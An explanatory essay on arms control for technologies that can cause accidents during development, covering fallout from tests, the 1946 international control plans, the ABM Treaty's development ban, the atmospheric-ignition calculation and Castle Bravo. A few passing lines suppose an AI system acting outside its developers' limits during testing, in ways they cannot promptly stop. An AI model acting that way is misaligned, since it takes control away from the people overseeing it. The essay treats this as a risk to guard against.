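# Arms control for technologies that can cause uncontrolled accidents during development

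## What is a development accident, and what does arms control do?

Arms control is agreed or reciprocal restraint between potential enemies on the research, development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons. Most writing on it concerns what weapons would do in a war. A development accident is widespread harm that a technology causes before its builders have finished it. For example, a nuclear test can spread radioactive dust over other countries, a germ can escape from a laboratory, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system can act outside its limits while its developers are still testing it. Such accidents can give rival states a reason for restraint even if none of them plans to attack.

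### What arms control covers

The modern idea of arms control took shape between 1958 and 1962. Governments had negotiated over general disarmament since 1945 without result (Larsen, *An Introduction to Arms Control*, 2002), and a group of strategists turned to limited measures that governments might accept while they stayed hostile to each other. One of them, the mathematician Donald Brennan, defined arms control broadly in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, as a cooperative approach to armament policy. That policy covered the amount and kind of weapons a state has, and their development, deployment and use, in calm periods, crises and wars.

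Under that definition, disarmament is only one form of arms control. A ban on weapon tests limits arms without removing any, and Brennan thought the idea also allowed two states to agree to build more of some weapon if that made both safer. He did not think arms control required a treaty. He counted the unarmed border between the United States and Canada and the non-use of gas in the Second World War as examples, though he admitted that many of his colleagues kept the term for explicit agreements.

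States can agree on restraint at any stage of a weapon's life. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists these stages as research, development, production, deployment and use. Testing should be listed separately, because a test may be the first time a weapon can hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

- Research is the search for the knowledge that a weapon would need. In 1985 the Soviet Union sought a ban that reached back this far, on "space-strike arms", according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.
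- Development turns the knowledge into a working design. Non-proliferation treaties act here or earlier, by keeping the underlying technology from states that lack it.
- Testing shows whether the design works. In the 1972 treaty on defences against missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* sets out.
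- Production fills the arsenals. Some agreements forbid it, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions do, and others allow it up to a fixed number.
- Deployment puts weapons where forces could use them. An early agreement kept weapons and forces out of the Antarctic.
- Use is the last stage, and some agreements restrict nothing else.

A limit on deployment or use comes too late to prevent a development accident. For example, a state could keep a promise never to use a weapon in war and still poison its neighbours by testing it.

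### The rivalry behind it, and three aims

The strategists of 1960 started from deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. Brennan's examples in Daedalus ranged from a policeman on his beat to the American bomber force. The other side has to believe both the threat and that it will escape punishment if it complies, or it has little reason to hold back. Deterrence works by influencing decisions, so a threat cannot stop a valve from failing, but it may lead a government to reconsider the programme in which the valve could fail.

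When one state builds up forces to deter a rival, the rival may think they are meant for attack. Neither can be sure of the other's purpose, so each assumes the worst and arms in response, and both may end up less secure even if they wanted only safety. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Larsen describes how it can lead, through arms races and political tension, to more severe crises and possibly to war. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had spent some fifteen years working on American defences, wrote in his foreword to the Daedalus issue that the Soviet Union had matched every American advance. Since neither country would lag for long, he wrote, each was in effect "running an arms race with itself".

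Arms control tries to soften that dilemma through cooperation. Michael Krepon writes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that its most widely used definition comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They named three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the scope and violence of a war if one comes. According to Larsen, limits on the weapons best suited to a surprise attack would make war less likely. If both sides gave up a type of weapon, they would save the money for its research, production and upkeep, and smaller arsenals would do less damage in a war. In practice, preventing war, and above all a surprise nuclear attack, came to overshadow the other two aims.

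Development accidents fit a little awkwardly into this scheme, because they are not wars and can happen to a state that has no plan to fight one. They belong most naturally under the "costs and risks" of the competition, a phrase Schelling used again in *The Future of Arms Control* (1961). Reducing those costs and risks was one of the aims pushed aside by the focus on preventing war. Brennan's formula in *Daedalus* accommodates development accidents better. He wrote that the basic goal is to reduce the hazards of present armament policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves add. Fallout from a test is plainly such a hazard. The controls add the risk that a rival will sign the agreement and secretly go on developing the forbidden weapon.

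That chance is why states want verification. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel of government experts defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. According to a later United Nations document, this judgement is political as well as technical, even where it can draw on objective data. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, compares verification to checking tickets on a train. Verification should catch cheats, deter others and build confidence among the parties.

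States can verify compliance with a treaty without inspectors. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, notes that the two superpowers relied on their own intelligence services for several Cold War treaties. Citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the paper adds that letting inspectors in carries a risk, because a state that is open enough to prove its compliance may also reveal to the other side where to strike. Inspectors are also unlikely to find some violations. The United Nations panel warned that when states develop certain weapons, or goods with both civilian and military uses, a breach "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

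### What counts as a development accident

A development accident is unintended harm that a technology causes while people are researching, building or testing it, before anyone decides to use it. Unlike "arms control", the term is not established. In 1954, for example, fallout from the American Castle Bravo nuclear test reached people well outside the test area. Although the test was deliberate, this was a development accident because nobody intended the harm.

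Accidents with deployed weapons are a different problem, because a deployed weapon is finished and its owner has procedures for handling it. Schelling (1960), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mentioned newspaper evidence that a nuclear weapon could drop out of an aircraft in peacetime. He thought that spending more on communications and command could improve safety, and that a smaller arms budget might therefore mean worse protection against malfunction. The builders of an unfinished technology may not yet know what can go wrong with it, and are often testing it to find out.

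An accidental war is a war that begins with a mishap, a false alarm or a misunderstanding. Schelling disliked the popular picture of it, in which machines take over. "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote. A meteor on a radar screen becomes dangerous only when a government believes that striking first brings an enormous advantage, and so dares not wait for better evidence. He therefore distinguished forces that are prone to accidents from forces that are prone to accidental war. Bombers on constant patrol may have more accidents than bombers on the ground, but they would survive a surprise attack, and a government that knows this can wait for better evidence. A development accident can do harm without any such decision, since fallout comes down whether or not any government reacts to it. It could also lead to an accidental war if one state mistook another's failed test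 for an attack.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to do harm, whereas an accident is unintended. In GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that analysts had mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidental failure. They argued that some dangers fit neither category, such as a destabilising effect on nuclear deterrence. Their point also applies to the causes of development accidents. The immediate cause may be a technical fault, but nobody may have caught the fault because a race left no time for checks.

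The word "accident" can also suggest that nobody was to blame, though contributors to the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* disagreed about this. One of them, Rohin Shah, thought that the word tends to assign blame when the product is already on the market. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and blame Boeing for them. He allowed that in other settings the word does suggest no one was at fault. It is simpler to keep blame out of the definition. A reckless test that causes unintended harm is still a development accident, and the recklessness matters when governments argue over who should pay.

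### Shared risk, and how technologies differ

A shared risk is a danger that falls on rivals and bystanders as well as on the state that runs the programme. Fallout from a nuclear test is one example, because the wind can carry it to neighbours, rivals and countries that have no part in the contest. When a prototype aircraft crashes, by contrast, it kills its crew and its owner loses money and time, but a rival loses nothing and may even gain.

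Brennan wrote in Daedalus that, in a war, the blast of one high-yield thermonuclear weapon could wreck an area of several hundred square miles, and its fallout could kill unprotected people over several thousand. A test at full yield releases the same energy, and people are safe from it only to the extent that the test's location, its depth and the weather keep the debris away from them.

A shared risk gives rivals a reason to bargain, whereas the safety of each other's test pilots never did. It may also give third countries a say in the negotiations. Hedley Bull, another founder of the field, whom Larsen quotes, acknowledged that arms control might rest on interests that belong only to the rivals or on interests shared more widely. But a shared risk isn't necessarily an equal one. The state running the programme expects to own the weapon, so it may accept a danger that its neighbours, who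 get nothing in return, would refuse.

Technologies vary in how far the harm from a development accident spreads, whether anyone can stop it once it starts, and whether outsiders can see it.

How far an accident's harm can spread determines who has a stake in preventing it. For an aircraft accident, that is mostly the crew and their employer. For a large explosion in the open air, it may be a whole region, and for the release of a germ that passes easily between people, it may be everyone.

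Accidents differ not only in how far the harm reaches but also in whether people can stop it. A nuclear explosion ends almost at once. Nobody can recover the radioactive dust it spreads, but no more dust forms and the radioactivity fades. A germ multiplies, so an outbreak that doctors catch early may end after a few cases, while one they miss keeps growing. An early warning from the country where the outbreak began is therefore very useful to every other country.

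Even within a single weapons programme, a large explosion sends signals across borders, but the laboratory work before it may send none. This is why Brennan could write in 1960 of a network for detecting bomb tests, and why CNAS can still name nuclear weapons among those that states can develop in secret. An accident inside a closed laboratory can stay unknown abroad until people fall ill, and the government responsible may prefer to keep quiet. Neighbouring countries then cannot protect themselves in time and have no good way to tell how dangerous the programme is.

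### Two kinds of race

Whether a shared risk leads to restraint depends partly on what each rival most wants. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article in the journal *World Politics*, examines how well unilateral gestures, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation can calm arms races that arise from different patterns of preferences. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has names for two of these patterns.

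In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Suppose two states could each build a new weapon. Building it gives a state a lead if the other holds back, and keeps it from falling behind if the other builds. So both build, and they spend resources on a race that leaves neither ahead. A promise alone does not help, because each would still gain by breaking it.

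In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing only if the other races. Neither is tempted by a one-sided lead, but a state that wants restraint may still race because it fears that its rival will. Schelling described a similar situation without using the name. He argued that if the Russians knew American forces could safely wait out an ambiguous alarm, they could wait as well, and each side's calm would support the other's. He saw the same difficulty at the end of a crisis, when both sides might want to stand down from high alert but neither would dare to do so first.

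Outside observers can't easily tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, because in both the rivals arm and each cites the other as the reason. A government that intends to cheat can also pretend it only wants reassurance. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists such misrepresentation and imperfect intelligence among the sources of uncertainty that complicate arms races. The difference matters to anyone drafting an agreement because it changes what inspectors have to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to catch a party that wants to cheat, and do so early enough for the other side to respond, while in an assurance game they mainly have to show each party that the other is holding back.

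## How has arms control treated unfinished weapons?

Early arms control theorists wrote a good deal about accidents, but nearly always about accidents that might start a war. They paid much less attention to the harm that making a weapon can cause. Two of the field's founding books, *Strategy and Arms Control* by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin and *The Control of the Arms Race* by Hedley Bull, came out in 1961.

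### What the founders meant by an accident

Neither book's definition of arms control clearly covers weapons research and testing. Bull defined it as restraint that states exercise internationally over the level, character, deployment or use of their armaments. That list omits research and testing, although a limit on the "character" of weapons could cover them. Schelling and Halperin wrote of the "costs and risks" of the arms competition, but their formal definition narrows this to the "political and economic costs" of preparing for war. Illness from a weapon test does not fit easily into either category.

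The political scientist Robert Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that crisis stability was the main contribution of the people writing about arms control in 1960. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by striking first. Schelling and Halperin called the advantage of striking first "the most mischievous character of today's strategic weapons", because even a peaceful government might attack if it thought war was coming anyway. In this theory, an accident matters mainly because it could be mistaken for an attack by the other side.

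In his essay for *Daedalus*, Schelling (1960) wanted arms control to make retaliatory forces "less accident-prone", but he was concerned with the forces that would have to survive a surprise attack, not with the laboratories and test sites behind them. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that the remedy for accidental war is to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents, and that deterrence can influence those decisions.

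Critics of deterrence had the same kind of accident in mind. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, doubted that governments could keep almost foolproof control over weapons that were growing in number and sophistication. They thought nobody could quantify the chance of human error or mechanical failure. They proposed sorting arms race activities by how prone to accidents they were, but they still worried that an error or failure would start a war.

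All these writers knew about fallout. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban in Geneva since 1958. But the general theory still focused on crisis stability, and Jervis found that it did so three decades later.

### Why complicated systems fail

Sociologists studied why accidents happen. Charles Perrow examined the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He looked at whether a system was complex and whether it was tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators then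 cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor held too much water.

Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident, however careful its staff are. He therefore called these accidents "normal", though they may be rare. Adding a safety device does not always help, because the device is one more part that can interact with the others.

Perrow also sorted industries by these two properties. He classed military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents as complex and tightly coupled. He classed research firms as complex but loosely coupled, since people in a laboratory can usually stop when something looks wrong. By this reasoning, the danger grows when builders move from laboratory work to a test they cannot interrupt. Perrow put genetic engineering with the tightly coupled systems, even though much of it happens in laboratories.

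A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had reached more hopeful conclusions by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They found that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few failures. These organisations put safety first, keep backups, let people on the spot act, and train constantly. The group's work became known as high-reliability theory.

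The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear forces. Nuclear command should be a good case for high reliability, because political leaders give it great attention, its staff are disciplined, and everyone suffers if it fails. Sagan nevertheless found a long series of near misses, and some of the worst involved tests. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where other missiles carried nuclear warheads. Two days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. It was a false alarm, raised when a satellite came over the horizon while someone was running a test tape of such an attack.

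Sagan also found that some safeguards created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was on patrol partly so that its crew could check whether the radar was still there if communications failed. If it had crashed onto the radar, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with both at once and concluded that an attack had begun.

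La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described the conditions for reliable operation and had never promised that accidents would not happen. The historical record can't settle the matter, because the absence of accidental nuclear war could be due to good organisation or to luck. High-reliability theory is harder to apply to unfinished weapons. A carrier crew becomes reliable by landing aircraft thousands of times, but the builders of a new technology have no such experience.

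Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied Perrow's idea of normal accidents to military AI in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He drew two fairly encouraging lessons from nuclear history, that institutions built around a norm can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. His third lesson was that many military uses of AI will remain vulnerable to normal accidents. He therefore thought it largely inadequate to offer assurances of "meaningful human control", which means that a person keeps real authority over what a weapon does.

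### Danzig: a lead can add to the danger

*Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), by former United States Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, considers what such accidents mean for a country that wants to stay ahead in technology. American strategy assumes that better technology deters attack. Danzig accepts this but points out that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence".

Danzig then argues that pursuing superiority makes accidents more likely. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another. He expects them to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are undesigned behaviours that appear only when the parts work together. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon after it appears, and he expects them to spend less on safety. Each American advance therefore increases the number of places where something can go wrong. He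 sees no reliable way to estimate the resulting risk.

Danzig describes all of this as the military losing control of what it creates. "Loss of control" often means something narrower, that a system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot promptly stop. His argument covers both meanings. Its weakest step is the claim about other countries' safety standards, which is an expectation rather than a finding. The United States itself conducted the Castle Bravo test, which exposed more than 600 people to fallout.

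In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Danzig said that nuclear weapons had been easier to contain than AI or gene editing because they can't copy themselves or change their own controlling code. He also doubted that a human operator would be much of a safeguard, since an operator who acts only on information from computers is not an independent check. In the article's example, from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile. The crew did not override it in time, and two airmen died. The Army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic mode back on, and an American Navy pilot died.

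Danzig wants designers to plan for failure and recovery from the start, because controls are very costly to add once people depend on a technology. He also wants the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, because pathogens, radiation or AI systems that another country releases by accident "could become as much our problem as theirs". He proposes doing this through agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

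His report reproduces a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, used before starting a programme. The checklist covers how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if it leaked, and whether foreign spies might misread the programme's purpose. It also covers whether defences could be developed first and whether design could make the technology harder to steal or mass-produce. These questions are useful for assessing an unfinished technology, but none directly addresses whether the programme itself could cause an accident.

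### Preventive arms control

Preventive arms control means assessing weapons during research or development and, if necessary, limiting them before any army depends on them. German researchers, including the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Götz Neuneck, did much of the work on it from the 1990s onward. Altmann applied it at length in *Military Nanotechnology* (2006).

The method has four steps. Analysts first assess what the technology could do, and then how armed forces might use it. Next, they judge the likely results against a set of criteria. If the results look dangerous, they design limits and ways to verify them. Altmann arranged the criteria in three groups:

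- Arms control and international law: the technology should not undermine existing or planned treaties, break humanitarian law or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.
- Stability: it should not make the military situation less stable, start a technological arms race or spread dangerous equipment and knowledge to more states or groups.
- People, the environment and society: it should not endanger human health, the environment and sustainable development, social and political systems, or the infrastructure on which a society depends.

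The last group is the most important for development accidents because it covers harm in peacetime, including harm from testing, as well as a weapon's effects in war. The criteria aren't weighted, however, so governments could agree on all of them and still disagree about a weapon that seemed likely to improve stability but was dangerous to test.

The usual example of a preventive agreement is the 1995 protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which governments adopted before such weapons were in wide use. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states thought these lasers caused unnecessary suffering, which made control more desirable. Even this protocol does not forbid states to develop the lasers, only to use them or transfer them to others.

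Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable, but nobody knows exactly how valuable an unfinished weapon will be. This may make agreement easier at first, because no armed service has built its plans around the weapon. But a government that expects a decisive advantage will want to find out how valuable the weapon is before it accepts limits.

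In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) argues that governments need standing international institutions that can act before a technology spreads, because preventing a capability from spreading may be much easier than destroying it afterwards. His main example of the present system is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. After eight years of talks, governments met in December 2021, found almost no common ground and barely agreed to ten more days of discussion.

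### International ownership: the plans of 1946

The first attempt to control a weapon at its source went much further than any assessment. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were uniquely destructive, that there was no adequate defence against them and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In January 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants led by David Lilienthal to devise a system of control. They worked for about seven weeks and visited the facilities at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

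*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began by looking for a good inspection system and found none. It concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard against bomb-making if every country could mine uranium and run its own plants. Power and weapons programmes use the same mines and much of the same plant, so inspectors would have to judge what the owners meant to do with them. National rivalry would also give each country a reason to push its legal activities as close to a bomb as it could.

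*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed giving the dangerous activities to an international Atomic Development Authority instead of leaving them to individual countries. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the production plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. The report rejected a complete international monopoly because it would have disrupted too much ordinary industry and research. The plan would have made verification simpler, because any private uranium mine would be a violation and inspectors would not need to judge its purpose.

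The consultants used "dangerous" to mean dangerous to international security, so they sorted activities by whether they could lead to a bomb rather than whether they could poison people nearby. The plan would still have affected development accidents, because it barred countries from doing their own research on atomic explosives. It would have moved that work to the Authority without making it safer.

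The change was to happen in stages, beginning with raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the opening negotiations might cut up to a year from the five a capable country would need to build its own bomb. Details of the bomb's construction would come last. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened.

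Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The Soviet Union proposed reversing the order, so that governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before working out controls. It also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

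The American plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and halt its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet plan asked the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Trager correctly attributes the failure to the Soviet refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions, but the order of the steps gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. The consultants had found a way to manage without trust once the Authority was running, but not in the years before that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

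### A ban on development: the ABM Treaty

A quarter of a century later, in Article V of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the two countries did agree to ban the development of mobile and space-based defences. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* shows that the ban also covered launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972) extended the ban to interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

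The purpose was to prevent breakout, in which a state resumes a forbidden programme, secretly or openly, to gain a lead. Each side could keep a small number of fixed launchers. If one side had also finished designing a mobile system, it could have built many copies quickly and defended its whole country before the other side could respond.

The treaty did not define "develop", and the Russian text uses a verb closer to "create". The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a prototype or "breadboard" model, a rough working version, moved from the laboratory to field testing. The negotiators drew the line there because each side relied on satellites and other intelligence equipment to check the other, and these could observe a missile test but not an indoor experiment. Soviet negotiators implicitly accepted the American reading, but the two sides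 never wrote it down as a formal definition.

The American delegation also tried to define testing by events the other side could see. In April 1972 it stated that an interceptor would count as tested for missile defence if, for example, it flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range missile. The Americans named the test ranges they knew of, including a Soviet one near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied that each country could identify the other's ranges by its own means.

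This limit was reasonable for missile defence, since an interceptor in a laboratory cannot hurt anyone abroad. A similar rule for nuclear weapons would prevent fallout, because it would forbid the first explosion. But the rule would come too late for a germ that can escape from the laboratory, or for an AI system that can do damage while its developers are still testing it on their own computers.

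The later dispute was mostly about which technologies Article V covered. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on a nationwide missile defence that might use lasers and other weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts". Harbour's *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* describes this as a new interpretation of the treaty.

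Supporters of the broad reading relied on Agreed Statement D, under which the two countries would discuss specific limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles". *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) argues that this statement would be superfluous if the rest of the treaty already covered such systems. But Statement D opens by referring to the duty not to deploy systems except as Article III provides, and Article III is about fixed land-based systems. On the traditional reading, the statement stops a country from deploying lasers at its permitted sites without a further agreement, while Article V still forbids developing them in space. Statement D therefore has its own purpose on that reading, so the argument that it would be superfluous is weak.

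There was less disagreement about when development begins. Even the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, which defended the broad reading, agreed that it begins with testing. People could still argue about individual experiments. A programme could stay within the rules by testing a device too limited to count as a component of a missile defence, and the Pentagon called one of its airborne sensors an "adjunct".

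In practice, the Reagan administration kept to the narrower reading. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted the administration to abandon that reading, wrote in *Weighing the Evidence* that the programme consisted mainly of conceptual designs and laboratory tests, with some field projects for fixed land-based systems. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrower, traditional reading in 1993. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, according to Atomic Archive, and the treaty's limits on American development and testing ended on 13 June 2002.

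## What did nuclear test accidents do for the test bans?

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test exposed islanders and fishermen to radioactive fallout, and within weeks people abroad were calling for an end to nuclear testing. A treaty nine years later banned the tests that spread the most fallout but allowed underground tests to continue. Other countries could measure fallout and protest about it. The bomb's builders had earlier considered a much larger danger, but in secret, so nobody else could object.

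### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If an explosion heated some of the air enough to start fusion, and that fusion heated the air around it, the reaction might spread across the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later described his alarm, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance.

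The best-known version of the calculation is report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, which Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released. It dates from 1946, a year after the first test, but physicists on the project had worked on the question before the test.

The three physicists compared how fast a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the patch hot. The comparison comes down to one ratio:

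safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the ratio fell below one at some temperature, the air could burn by itself from there on.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that all the energy would stay where the reaction released it. They also considered whether an explosion over the sea might add hydrogen to the air as steam, and found that it would make little difference.

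Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the safety factor shrank as the air got hotter, and above a hundred billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. The bombs then under consideration could not heat enough air to that temperature. A far larger bomb might, but the physicists expected that in a large mass of hot air the electrons would also collide with the escaping radiation and lose energy to it, adding to the losses.

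They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called "further work on the subject highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. However, Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314 that Konopinski's work had put the question to rest.

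In 1945, only a few people knew that anyone had asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. More than two thousand nuclear tests have since taken place without doing so, but every country shared whatever risk there was at the time. Other governments could not check the calculation of the risk or negotiate over it because they did not know about it.

### Castle Bravo

The United States tested an experimental hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered on behalf of the United Nations. The test's planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and the largest of any American test.

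The designers misjudged how the bomb's fuel would react. About 40 per cent of its lithium was lithium-6, and the rest was the heavier lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked into Armageddon* calls this the "tritium bonus". *The Black Hole Case* instead says the lithium-7 turned into lithium-6, which does not match the usual account. The American government's own explanation was still classified in 2014. The same mistake caused the next test in the series, Castle Romeo, to reach 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield.

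Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue in *Castle Bravo* that the inhabited islands would have been contaminated even without the reaction that the designers missed. A bomb of the expected size would still have sent a huge cloud into the stratosphere. The 7-megaton Union test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes. The designers had also told the task force running the test, whose rules for protecting people were supposed to assume the highest possible yield, that 15 megatons was possible.

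In this account, the forecasters erred by allowing too little for debris falling from the stratosphere. Scientists had little data before the test, so they scaled up the fallout from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Bravo turned out to be more than ten thousand times larger. Their map put the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area, but the planners had little confidence in it.

The official explanation at the time was different. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on 31 March that the wind had shifted unexpectedly, and *The Bravo Accident* repeats this. But the task force's records show that the winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by only about ten degrees, and its weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad. Kunkle worked for Los Alamos and Ristvet for a Pentagon agency, so neither was independent,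 but on this point they contradict the official explanation and the original measurements support them.

Bravo's fallout was worse because the test was designed to collect measurements. The bomb exploded on a reef and sucked up pulverised coral, and the heavier radioactive grains fell back within hours. The task force fired four of the six bombs in the series from barges, partly to reduce local fallout, but Bravo had to stand on land because the scientists had attached long pipes and other instruments to it. Dropping the bombs from aircraft would have cut the fallout dramatically. The planners rejected this partly because an unfinished bomb lacked the usual safety devices and might go off if the aircraft crashed near Honolulu, and partly because they would have lost most of their measurements.

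### The people under the cloud

Later that morning, powder began to fall on Rongelap Atoll, a little over 100 miles away. It whitened people's hair and stuck to their skin. Many thought it was snow, and some played in it and ate it, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes. Twenty-eight American servicemen were on nearby Rongerik, where an automatic instrument recorded the radiation until its pen went off the scale at 2:50 p.m. Nobody there had been trained to interpret its readings. The servicemen's radio message took more than an hour to reach the radiation specialist on the command ship.

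The task force evacuated Rongelap on 3 March and Utirik, farther east, on 4 March. Anyone who had stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens of external radiation from Bravo, compared with a limit of 3.9 roentgens for task force personnel.

Ailuk Atoll, south of Utirik, received less fallout, and the task force left its roughly 400 inhabitants there. A later estimate put their exposure at 13 roentgens, over three times the limit for the Americans. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, two available ships could have evacuated everyone, which would have cut the exposure by about two-thirds. Moving people was dangerous too, since two rafts had nearly overturned in the surf during the evacuation of Utirik. Still, the Americans exposed the islanders to a dose that their own volunteers would have needed special permission to take. Counts of the victims vary partly because of decisions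 like this one, since 236 islanders were evacuated but about 665 were overexposed.

American doctors treated the evacuees and also studied them as a rare source of data on how fallout affects people. Doctors had recommended that the Rongelap islanders avoid any further exposure for at least twelve years, but the islanders went home in 1957, when radiation there was still about eight times the normal level. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for as much as 1.6 per cent of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970. According to an article posted by the National Security Archive, the institute's estimate for the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae was 55 per cent.

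The secret got out because of a tuna boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* (*Lucky Dragon*), which was fishing about 85 miles east of the explosion with 23 men aboard. The boat was outside the official danger area, which the Navy had drawn mainly to keep spies away, and American search aircraft had missed it. The crew were ill when they reached Japan on 14 March. Japanese doctors asked what was in the ash so that they could treat the crew, but the Americans refused to say because its composition was secret. Strauss suggested privately that the boat was a "Red spy ship".

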